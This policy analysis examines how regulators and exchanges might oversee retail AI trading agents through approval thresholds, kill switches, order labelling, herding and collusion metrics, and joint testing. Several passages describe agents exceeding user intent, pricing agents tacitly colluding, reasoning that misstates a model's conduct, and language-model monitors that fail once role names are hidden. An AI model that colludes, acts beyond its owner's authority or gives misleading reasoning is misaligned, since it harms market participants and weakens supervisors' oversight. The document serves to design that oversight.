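On June 23, 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent thirteen questions to Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Foster (2026), asked for written answers by July 31. The questions fall into four groups:

- Five ask what the SEC has already done. They cover consultations with brokers and AI firms, any formal approval, the guardrails it requires, and whether it has analysed models' ability to comply with securities law.
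- Five concern duties. The lawmakers ask whether using an outside agent relieves a broker of any obligation, what liability developers bear, when an agent or its developer must register, whether agents must act in the user's best interest, and who protects customers' data.
- Two concern the market, including herding by similar agents and trades based on false information or hidden instructions.
- One asks whether the SEC's existing powers are sufficient or Congress needs to act.

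The lawmakers also urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal, which it withdrew in 2025, on conflicts of interest in brokers' prediction software. The proposal would have covered software that nudges customers towards trades that profit the broker, but would have done less about an agent that loses money through mistakes rather than a conflict of interest.

The SEC doesn't seem to have answered publicly by the deadline. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a personal blog post, reported finding no response by August 13. The SEC may have answered later or replied to the lawmakers privately.

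The clearest American guidance comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Its 2026 oversight report named AI agents as a new risk. The concerns listed in The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* include agents that act without approval or exceed what the user intended. The 2027 report appeared on December 7, 2026. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, FINRA suggests giving agents narrow access to firms' systems and none to trading, payment or account-modification systems, keeping detailed logs, and establishing clear authority to shut agents down.

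The last suggestion seems to concern the agents that firms use themselves, not the trading agents that brokers now sell to customers, and FINRA offers it as good practice rather than as a rule. On event contracts, FINRA's main concern is that brokerage employees will trade on confidential information. It has therefore given brokers cautious advice about their own agents and much less advice about their customers' agents.

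The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* called it an open question whether customers' agents satisfy FINRA's Rule 3110, which requires brokers to supervise. But the rule mainly covers people who work for the broker, not customers' software. The lawmakers' question about registration matters because an agent or developer that had to register could come under supervision that doesn't apply to a customer's tool.

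Europe hasn't filled the gap either. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not trading. In April 2026, the Bank of England's Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. By June she was telling central bankers that more sophisticated governance might be needed. Seers (2026) described this as a possible shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) noted that she proposed no specific rules.

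### Approving every trade

In the same June speech, Breeden said that relying on a person to check every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". She was talking about the whole financial system, including payments. Her objection is weaker for small traders, because many of them place only a few trades a week and Robinhood already requires approval by default.

Requiring customers to approve each order catches mistakes that are visible on the order. A customer who sees a request to buy 500 contracts at up to 61¢, when the best offer is 52¢, has a good chance of noticing. The customer can't easily tell whether the agent's 60% estimate that a drug will be approved is right, because they have probably read less about the drug than the agent has. Many people will also stop reading the requests after fifty harmless ones. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) saw a similar concern in FINRA's 2026 report,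 about a set-it-and-forget-it mindset at brokerages.

The time spent on approvals could also remove the main benefit that agents offer thin markets. In the earlier market-making example, an agent earns $5 a day after costs. Suppose it changes its quotes twenty times a day and its owner takes a minute to approve each change. At $30 an hour, that is $10 of the owner's time, which turns the $5 profit into a $5 loss. Those twenty minutes are also more than the fifteen a person would need to follow the contract without an agent.

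Apart from any benefit of human judgement, requiring approval spreads orders out, because people answer their phones at different times. If the sixty owners in the flash crash approved their agents' sales over four hours, the 1,070 surplus contracts would reach the market at fewer than five a minute. Buyers would have time to notice a fall that no news explained. This would be a poor reason to require approval for every order, since a short random delay on agents' orders would spread them out just as well without taking up owners' attention.

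A sensible compromise would require approval only for unusual orders, such as those above a set cost or more than a few cents from the midpoint. The Next Web reported that Robinhood has a similar option for shopping, where customers who give an agent a Robinhood credit card can choose to approve every purchase or only those above a certain amount. In the drug example, a 3¢ limit would let the agent buy 100 contracts at 52¢ without approval but make it ask before paying 55¢ or 61¢. The rule would also need to count several small orders as one, or an agent could buy everything in the order book in small pieces without asking.

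### Stopping every agent at once

A kill switch can stop one agent, all of a broker's agents, or automated traders across a market. Customers already have the first kind, and European trading firms must have a kill switch for their own algorithms. The Bank of England is looking at the third kind. Breeden said the Bank's simulations of herding can also explore whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported in September that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, had called for a kill switch.

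A switch that stops only agents is attractive because people could keep trading. A person who has read the original court ruling could buy from panicked sellers while the agents that misread it are stopped. An ordinary halt would stop that buyer too.

The difficulty is what to do with the agents' standing orders. Suppose agents had posted all the bids at 40¢ or more in the flash-crash book. Cancelling them would lower the highest bid from 48¢ to 30¢, so the next person to sell would get 18¢ less. Firms' automatic stops had a similar effect on share prices in 2010. If the bids stayed in place and bad news arrived, no agent could withdraw them, and the agents' owners would have to buy at outdated prices.

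Borrowing makes it more dangerous to stop an agent's trading completely, because the agent couldn't reduce its position before a forced sale. A better switch would block orders that open or enlarge positions, let agents cancel orders and reduce positions, and pause all trading in the contract if too few bids remained.

The switch would also have to work automatically. Knight's staff took about 45 minutes to stop their own faulty software, and a few dozen agents could empty a thin book before an official had heard of the contract. The switch would also need a way to identify which orders came from agents. Robinhood can do this for orders placed through its agent accounts, but an exchange that accepts orders from customers' own software often can't tell whether an agent placed them.

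Authorities could instead cut agents off from services they depend on. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, proposed withdrawing access to payment networks as a de facto kill switch. That would work well against an agent that needs to move money, but slowly against one that trades from an account its owner has already filled. Agents could still trade with the $250 million in Robinhood's agent accounts, for example.

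The companies that supply the models could act faster. OpenAI or Anthropic could stop thousands of Robinhood's in-app agents by suspending a model. An ordinary outage would also stop them, with no warning to their owners and nobody to manage the orders already in the book.

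## Detecting collusion, herding and manipulation by agents

Detecting collusion, herding or price manipulation by agents requires identifying their orders, as does operating a kill switch for them. US exchanges will soon have to report much more about their customers, but the published details of the new rule don't mention a requirement to report whether a language model is trading. Without that information, supervisors can measure suspicious patterns in thin markets but will struggle to tell which are innocent.

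### What a supervisor would need to see

In the invented flash crash, sixty agents sold a contract down to 30¢. To learn why, a supervisor would need to know:

- which orders came from agents
- which model, and which version of it, chose each trade
- what the model had read beforehand
- who owned the accounts

It matters who owns each agent because one manipulator running sixty agents could make the same trades as sixty unrelated people whose agents acted on the same story. No exchange appears to have all of this information.

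| Information | Polymarket's public ledger | Kalshi's private records |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades | Yes | Yes |
| Failed and cancelled orders | No | Yes |
| Owner of the account | No, only a wallet address | Yes |
| Whether a language model chose the trade | No | Usually not |
| Which model, and what it read | No | No |

Anyone can check a calculation made from Polymarket's ledger. Researchers could answer harder questions with Kalshi's records, but outsiders need the exchange's permission to use them, which two academics had for the 2024 election.

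Trading habits can't replace a label that identifies an account as an agent's. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) sorted 1,101 Polymarket wallets by behaviour and checked whether the descriptions still fitted a week later. The description of frequent trading held for 89.4% of wallets, but that of buying at low prices held for only 34.8%. Trading frequency would therefore identify fast bots fairly reliably, but not language-model agents that seldom trade.

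### Measuring herding

The standard measure of herding comes from three economists, Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who devised it to study pension funds. *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) sets out the formula, which in simpler notation is:

herding = |B/N − p| − A

Here N is the number of agents that traded a contract and B is the number that bought. The expected share of buyers, p, is the group's average across all contracts in the same period. A is the average gap between B/N and p that would arise by chance if the agents decided independently.

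Suppose 20 agents trade a contract and 18 buy, when half would be expected to. The gap is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. If each agent independently had an even chance of buying, the number of buyers would differ from 10 by 1.76 on average, which is 0.088 of the 20 agents. Subtracting this from the gap gives a herding measure of 0.40 − 0.088, or about 0.31. A measure of zero would mean that the agents were no more one-sided than chance would predict.

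Twenty independent agents would split at least this unevenly about once in 2,500 times. That is strong evidence about a contract the supervisor already suspected, but a supervisor who checks 10,000 contracts should expect about four such splits by chance.

The measure works poorly in very thin contracts. If only three agents trade and all three buy, the gap is 0.50 and the chance adjustment is 0.25, so the measure is 0.25. That is close to the result for 18 out of 20, even though three independent agents take the same side by chance one time in four.

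Detecting herding requires a defined group of traders. Every purchase of a contract is also a sale, so purchases and sales balance across the whole market. A supervisor can see that agents were mostly buying and people mostly selling only if it knows which accounts agents run.

Good news produces the same pattern. If a court ruling raises the true odds from 50% to 70%, most agents should buy, and so should most careful people. A supervisor could compare the prices that the agents' buying produced with later outcomes. If contracts that agents pushed to 70¢ pay out only 55% of the time, the agents probably shared a mistake.

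### Accounts that move together

A supervisor can also measure how often two accounts take the same side. Suppose two agents trade the same 100 contracts, and each buys Yes on half of them. If they agree on 62 contracts and disagree on 38, the correlation between their positions is 0.62 − 0.38, or 0.24.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) found correlations of about this size in a pilot experiment in which eleven agents played a minority game, where players choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Choices by agents running on the most capable models had an average correlation of 0.22 to 0.25, while those of the other agents were almost unrelated. The researchers also measured how widely the balance between the two sides swung, on a scale where random choices give 1. The swings reached 1.60 with six of the capable agents.

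Searching pairs of accounts for a correlation of 0.24 wouldn't work. Two independent accounts agree on at least 62 contracts out of 100 about 1% of the time, and 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs, so about 5,000 innocent pairs would look suspicious. If accounts declare which model they use, the correlation can be averaged over a known group, which is far more reliable. Sixty accounts that declared the same model would form 1,770 pairs, and an average correlation of 0.24 across all of them would almost never arise by chance.

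Market makers are the innocent traders most likely to be suspected of collusion. If customers rush to buy Yes before a football final, every market maker ends up selling it. Their positions then match closely, even if one is a bank's program, another is a language model and the third is a person.

### Spreads that stay wide

To detect collusion among makers, a supervisor has to compare their spreads with their losses to better-informed traders, which show up as the price moving against the maker after a sale. Suppose a maker sells at 52¢ when the midpoint is 50¢, and five minutes later the midpoint is 51¢. The maker charged 2¢ and kept 1¢. If the later move shrinks to half a cent on average and makers still sell at 2¢ above the midpoint, they keep 1.5¢. If several makers do this for weeks, although each could win customers by charging less, they may be colluding.

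The minimum price step can cause the same pattern. If the break-even offer falls from 51¢ to 50.4¢ and the exchange allows only whole cents, an honest maker will still charge 51¢. A maker with no rivals can also overcharge without colluding.

The spread is hard to measure. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) estimated what takers paid relative to the midpoint on Polymarket, and the median for 348 crypto markets was negative. That would mean takers were receiving the spread, so measurement error is a more likely explanation. Estimates like these are weak evidence that a market maker is charging a cent too much.

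### Wallets with one owner

Somebody who wants to look like a crowd can open many wallets. *The Signal Credibility Index for Prediction Markets* (2026) recommends four steps for finding them:

1. Group wallets that received their first deposit from the same address.
2. Group wallets that traded in the same direction in more than half of the time intervals over 30 days.
3. Remove or discount addresses that belong to exchanges and custodians, which hold money for many people.
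4. Run software that finds clusters in the remaining network of payments.

According to the paper, without identity records, none of these steps can establish who owns a wallet. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same crypto exchange appear to share a funder, which is why the third step is needed. But that step also makes it easy for a manipulator to hide by routing deposits through a large exchange, which breaks the trail.

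*The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) traced attacks that made matched trades fail before they settled on the blockchain. One source funded 24,539 new wallets in five days, and about two thirds of the attacking addresses appeared in only one failed trade before becoming inactive. Most of the money trails ended at exchanges. Blocking accounts one at a time would do little to stop an operator like this.

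A related test looks for wash trades, in which the same owner takes both sides to create the appearance of activity. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) measures how concentrated a wallet's trading partners are by squaring each partner's share of its volume and adding the results. A wallet that does 70% of its trading with one partner and 30% with another scores 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The paper excludes purchases by wallets that score 0.5 or more. In an obscure contract with one market maker, an innocent customer would score 1 because there is nobody else to trade with.

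*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* used simpler rules to count suspected wash trades and found a median of 0.97% of trades across 600 Polymarket markets, with a maximum of 22.2%. The true share is probably higher because these rules miss schemes that pass contracts around several wallets. False findings are also a risk. *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (2026), a study of a platform for joke tokens, notes that the numerical results of an earlier paper on groups of early buyers were withdrawn by its author in October 2026.

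### What trading agents record

In their November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues found no study that applied the herding tests, the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure or position correlation, to live trading by language-model agents. They also found none that recorded coordination across firms in a live market.

Most studies don't keep enough information to explain even a single trade. Ren and colleagues list five things a reviewer needs:

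- the inputs, with the time each arrived
- the agent's stated reasoning
- the link between the order and the purpose behind it
- the version and settings of the model
- any approval or override by a person

No study recorded more than three of the five. The stated reasoning, which is the least trustworthy, was among those most often recorded. The survey covers published research, so brokers may hold better records.

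A missing model version is a particular problem because companies update their models without notice, so a supervisor who reruns an agent after a crash may be testing a different model. Even with the right version, a supervisor would have to run the agent many times and compare how often it makes each decision, because the strongest models in one experiment repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time.

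Using another language model to monitor the agents isn't yet a solution. In a test described by Ren and colleagues, such monitors relied partly on names that revealed each agent's role. Without the names, the monitors' scores for catching misconduct fell by 8 to 18 points, and a simple detector trained on examples did better.

Public contests between agents are the easiest place to start measuring herding, because anyone can verify the trades on a blockchain. One contest had only six models trading real money. Six traders choosing sides at random would all agree about once in 32 times, so researchers would need many trades to distinguish herding from chance.

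### What regulators and exchanges watch for now

Current surveillance mostly looks for insider trading. In May 2026, the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, described the agency's tools in WIRED's *The US Is Using AI to Hunt Down Insider Trading on Polymarket*. They include in-house systems, Chainalysis software for tracing crypto payments, and Nasdaq's Smarts for detecting abuse on conventional exchanges. Selig said that feeding trading data into AI helps the agency decide where to investigate and when to send a subpoena. People still have to establish what happened. By October, Selig was saying that the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*).

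Identity records can matter more than sophisticated software for detecting misconduct. LexBlog describes allegations that a man used early access to information at Google to win $1.2 million through several pseudonymous accounts. The FBI allegedly linked the accounts after tracing one that he had opened with an Italian identity card.

The CFTC relies heavily on the exchanges, which its enforcement chief regards as the first line of defence against insider trading and manipulation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Prediction Markets*, and which must watch for spoofing and wash trading. Kalshi has suspended and penalised customers, and in June it began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify where they work, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets* (2026). WIRED reported that Polymarket had hired Chainalysis for its international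 venue and Palantir for its US sports markets.

Exchanges have a commercial reason to catch insiders. Mealey's Emerging Securities Litigation's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that ordinary users may leave if they believe they are always trading against insiders. Exchanges have less incentive to catch colluding market makers, since customers rarely notice paying an extra cent or two. Kalshi would also have to judge spreads in markets where its own affiliate is a market maker.

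The CFTC will soon receive better data. On November 23, 2026, it approved a rule on reporting event contracts (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). The new regime starts on January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). Exchanges will have to publish each trade's time, price and size as soon as practicable, according to an investment newsletter (Gayed, *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, 2026). The newsletter adds that, a year after the rule's publication, exchanges must also begin sending the CFTC daily files with each trader's name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer. The files must also identify anyone who guarantees the account or holds at least a 10% financial interest in it.

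These files should make linked accounts much easier to find. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders* reports that the requirement covers both Kalshi and Polymarket's US venue, so a supervisor could match one person's accounts on the two. Someone who finances sixty friends' accounts should be listed as an interest holder in each, if the friends answer honestly. The requirement does not cover Polymarket's international venue.

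Reports on large positions will help less because the July proposal set the reporting threshold at 125,000 contracts. Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets* describes this as high enough to exclude most retail traders. An average Robinhood agent account, with about $1,700, could reach it only by buying contracts for less than 1.4¢ each.

### Labelling agents

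The identity fields that Gayed lists include nothing about software. Other markets already label automated orders. European Union law requires exchanges to be able to identify, from flags that members attach, which orders algorithms generated and which algorithm generated each one. CME requires orders to show whether a person or a program entered them.

Copying these labels to event contracts would distinguish people from software, but not language models from simple bots. A useful label would record whether a language model chose the trade and, if so, which version. It should be attached to each order, because a customer may use one account for both an agent's trades and their own. Robinhood could add the label automatically to orders from its agent accounts. Customers who connect software directly to Kalshi would have to declare the model themselves, perhaps by requesting a separate access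 key for each agent.

Some people would falsely label an agent as a person. Manipulators have a good reason to do this, but most owners have little. Labels would therefore work better for measuring herding than for catching manipulators, because a supervisor can learn a lot about herding from the honest majority.

Privacy is a serious objection. Gayed calls the identity files a "surveillance mandate", and a leak could reveal how a named employee of a named company had bet on an election. Labels would be less sensitive, but an agent's instructions can reveal its owner's whole strategy. A broker could keep the instructions and hand them over only when a supervisor investigates a particular trade.

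The labels should stay private too. If everyone could see which standing orders came from language-model agents, fast bots would know which orders were likely to be canceled slowly, and people spreading false stories would know which contracts had the most agents to fool.

Storage is cheap by comparison. Robinhood's agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day. If each use produced a 10-kilobyte record, a year's records would fill about 110 terabytes, which costs a few thousand dollars a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Large firms can also build on their existing reporting systems. FIA (2026), the futures industry's trade association, supported reporting event contracts to the CFTC and noted that its members already file reports on large traders and on who owns and controls accounts. The extra work would be harder for small exchanges, and the largest cost for everyone would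 probably be staff to investigate false alarms.

### Testing agents together

A broker or developer could look for these problems before releasing an agent, but testing the agent alone would miss them. Collusion requires more than one agent, and a market maker tested against a recorded order book never faces a rival that retaliates. Goldstein makes this point about programs that learn from trading, whose behaviour depends on feedback from a market that includes other programs.

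Testing agents one at a time doesn't show whether their errors are correlated either, because an agent gets the same result whether or not other agents share its mistakes. The difference appears only when many agents trade together.

In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, software engineers Jain and Kiran (2025) describe a small test in which Google's Gemini decided how much of two products each of two simulated firms would make. When the instructions used neutral language about efficiency, each firm dominated a different product after two rounds. When they used language about dominating and undercutting the rival, the firms took five rounds to reach a partial split. A ten-round simulation is weak evidence, and some firms specialise for good reasons. But the result does show how testing one agent alone could mislead, because either firm on its own would seem to have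 sensibly picked a product.

A joint test for trading agents could run in four steps:

1. Put the agent in a simulated order book with copies of itself, agents on other models and simple bots.
2. Add a maker that charges less, and record whether the others cut their prices and later return to the old margin.
3. Give every agent the same false story and measure how far the price moves.
4. Repeat everything with the kinds of instructions customers write.

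The mix of agents in a test matters as much as the agents themselves. The capable models in *Crowded at the Frontier* herded less when they made up the whole population, so a test using only those models would have understated herding. Five models with three styles of instruction make 15 types of agent, which allow 3,060 different groups of four agents. Testing each group 20 times would take 61,200 runs, and some of the results would be out of date after the next model update. Testers would therefore have to sample the most likely mixtures.

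An exchange or regulator is better placed than a broker to run such tests, since a broker knows only its own customers' agents. Jain and Kiran propose requiring companies that set prices with language models to run simulations before release and disclose the models' instructions. The natural equivalent for retail trading is to test the default instructions a brokerage supplies, which thousands of customers may never change.

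### Proving collusion without a message

Even a clear pattern in agents' trading may not prove an offence. Two agents that both hold their offers at 55¢ may have owners who have never heard of each other. American antitrust law bans agreements to fix prices, but sellers who watch one another and independently keep prices high have usually not broken it. Courts look for a message between the sellers, or for conduct that would make little sense without an agreement.

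The US case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, shows that investigators look for a supplier that links competitors. According to Jain and Kiran, the Justice Department alleged that the software let landlords share sensitive data and align their rents. Two Kalshi market makers who separately choose Claude and tell it to maximise profit also share a supplier, but that supplier needn't pass either one's plans to the other.

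The agents' own notes are unreliable evidence of collusion. In one pricing experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, the most collusive model wrote openly about its intent to cooperate, while the model with the most faithful reasoning still charged more than the competitive price. A monitor that searched for suspicious sentences would catch the first and could miss the second. Owners' instructions are better evidence. If several accounts with different owners had an instruction never to undercut other market makers, an investigator would have a reason to ask whether the owners had talked to each other.

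With an agent's saved inputs and the right version of the model, a supervisor could also run an experiment. Suppose the agent offers 55¢ in 80 of 100 runs when it has the full history of its rival's prices, but in only 15 of 100 after the supervisor deletes the occasions when the rival retaliated against a price cut. That would be good evidence that the expected retaliation was keeping the price up. It wouldn't prove an agreement, because there may not have been one.

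Regulators could extend the law to cover such conduct, as Goldstein suggests they may need to. But a fine for a wide spread could punish a market maker for only covering losses to informed traders, and in a thin contract the maker might leave, removing most of the standing orders. An exchange can act on weaker evidence if its response does little harm when the suspicion is wrong. For example, it could pay another maker to post orders in the contract, or make the fee discounts it already gives professional makers depend on narrower spreads.
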